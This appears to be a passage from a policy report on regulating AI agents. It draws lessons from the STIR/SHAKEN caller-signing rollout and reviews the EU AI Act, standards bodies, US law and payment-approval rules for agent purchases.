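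Europe's revised product liability directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court must presume that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely financial loss, so the traveller couldn't use it to recover the €320.

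### Caller authentication: a full case

Phone fraudsters often make a false number appear on the victim's screen. The STIR/SHAKEN system lets the caller's phone company vouch for the number with a cryptographic signature. It is a good precedent for agents because it carries a signed statement between companies that may never have dealt with each other.

When a call starts, the caller's phone company attaches a signed token containing both phone numbers, the time and a grade. Grade A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. Grade C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to warn its customer or block the call.

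| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Two industry groups, ATIS and the SIP Forum, publish SHAKEN, a profile that adapts the IETF's draft for phone companies |
| February 2018 | The IETF publishes the finished STIR specifications |
| December 2019 | The TRACED Act becomes law |
| June 2021 | Deadline for large phone companies |
| June 2022 and June 2023 | Deadlines for most small ones, depending on their type |

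The TRACED Act gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 18 months to require STIR/SHAKEN, which it described as standards that industry had proposed. Congress didn't need a treaty organisation to approve them, which supports the claim that American law is open to consortium texts. Although engineers had finished the hard part before the law passed, the first deadline came more than three years after the final IETF text.

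The law had two large gaps. Companies with 100,000 lines or fewer got extra time, though the FCC later shortened the extension for one group of them because some small companies carried a lot of illegal traffic. Older networks that don't use internet technology got an open-ended extension while the industry looked for another method. A token can't cross such a network, so one old link anywhere on the route removes the signature. For example, if companies sign 60% of calls and a third of those cross an old link, only 40% of calls arrive signed.

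TransNexus, a vendor of call-signing software, measured a similar result. In 2024, three years after the main deadline, roughly two-fifths of calls arrived with a signature. That share is far higher than most of the voluntary internet safeguards reached in their first years, but low for a legal duty.

The effect on unwanted calls is harder to establish. YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app, estimated about 58 billion US robocalls in 2019 and 53 billion in 2024. Many robocalls, such as pharmacy reminders, are legal, so the total could stay high even if fraud fell. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell much further, from about 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024. But phone companies were also blocking more calls, and regulators were suing more offenders. Without a comparison group, neither figure shows whether the signatures reduced unwanted calls.

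A signature also proves only that a phone company vouched for the caller. In January 2024, calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. Lingo Telecom gave the calls an A even though they displayed a number that didn't belong to the caller, and it later paid a $1 million penalty. The receiving companies could check the signature on every call, but not whether Lingo had verified the caller before signing. A travel program that signs "the traveller approved €320" without asking the traveller would create the same problem.

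The FCC's most enforceable rule came alongside the signatures and requires each phone company to file a plan against illegal robocalls in a public database. Since September 2021, other companies have had to refuse calls that come directly from a company that isn't listed. This gave phone companies a legal duty to act as gatekeepers, whether or not it suited them commercially. A legislature could do the same with agents by requiring payment companies to refuse charges without a valid approval record. It would then have to police a limited number of payment companies instead of every hotel.

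### Where the law on agents stands

The AI Act comes closest to making oversight requirements binding. It requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically and to let a person intervene or halt them with a stop button or similar control. These duties start in December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Most of these duties would not apply to the Lisbon booking, because the listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and education, but not booking a hotel room. They would apply if an employer's agent screened job applicants and delegated part of the ranking to another company's agent, whether the two agents used A2A or email. But the Act regulates each AI system and the companies that provide or use it, not the protocol between the systems.

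The supporting standards have a similar gap. The European Commission has requested them in ten areas, including logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, but none of the ten is specifically about exchanges between agents. A logging standard could still require a company to record what its agent delegated and to whom, but an auditor might struggle to match two companies' logs unless the standard also specified a shared identifier.

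MCP as a whole fits none of the ten areas, so it is unlikely to become a harmonised standard. A signed approval record would fit under human oversight or logging. It could pass from the AAIF to ISO and then to CEN, which can adopt ISO standards in full. The last step isn't automatic. ISO/IEC 42001 already covers AI management, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions didn't match the AI Act and asked for a new standard on quality management. A consortium hoping to take this path should write its format to meet the Act's requirements from the start.

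The Commission expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first standards in 2026, after which it would begin its own review. If the standards are late, the duties can still take effect on the dates in the law, and providers will have to prove compliance without the presumption of conformity. The drafting has also drawn criticism for its lack of transparency. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

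American federal law covered agents even less. In a survey that stopped in October 2025, Faveri and colleagues found no federal law or regulation that applied to language models or agents. Laws against fraud and unfair business practices apply whatever software a company uses, so this finding is too strong if taken literally. But it does mean that no federal rule specifically required an agent to identify itself, keep a log or obey a stop command. At the state level, California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

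None of these laws and bills requires an agent to prove its identity to another company's agent, although the protocols already include most of the technology needed. American legislators could name a suitable consortium standard, as the TRACED Act did. European legislators would have to persuade a recognised standards body to adopt one or use the fallback in Article 41.

### Would a mandate freeze a bad design?

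Companies often object that a mandate locks in whatever design is current when the law passes. If a regulation had required MCP's March 2025 version, for example, companies would have had a legal reason to keep using dynamic registration after the maintainers moved to a safer method.

Legislators can avoid much of this by writing performance standards, which state the required result but not how to achieve it. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to prefer them. A rule might prohibit charging a traveller's card through an agent unless the traveller has approved the payee and the maximum amount. Companies could then replace their registration method, token format or entire protocol without waiting for a new law.

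EU payment law already does something close to this. When a customer pays online, the bank generally has to obtain an approval tied to the exact amount and payee, but the law doesn't prescribe a particular app or message format. Many charges that a merchant starts under an earlier authorisation are exempt. A hotel's agent that charges a stored card could fall under that exemption, so regulators would have to decide whether an agent's purchase counts as a payment started by the customer or by the merchant.

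If a rule leaves the method open, 50 travel companies may each prove approval in their own way. A payment server would then need 50 different checks, and a small hotel couldn't tell which proofs would satisfy a court. An outcome rule therefore works better with a recommended format. Companies that use the format get the presumption of conformity, and others can instead show that their method is as good. Article 41 already has this structure.

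The recommended format also needs a review date. The TRACED Act named a particular technology and required the FCC to reassess it every three years and replace it if necessary. Three years is too long for a protocol like MCP, but it may be about right for a small approval record that rarely needs to change.
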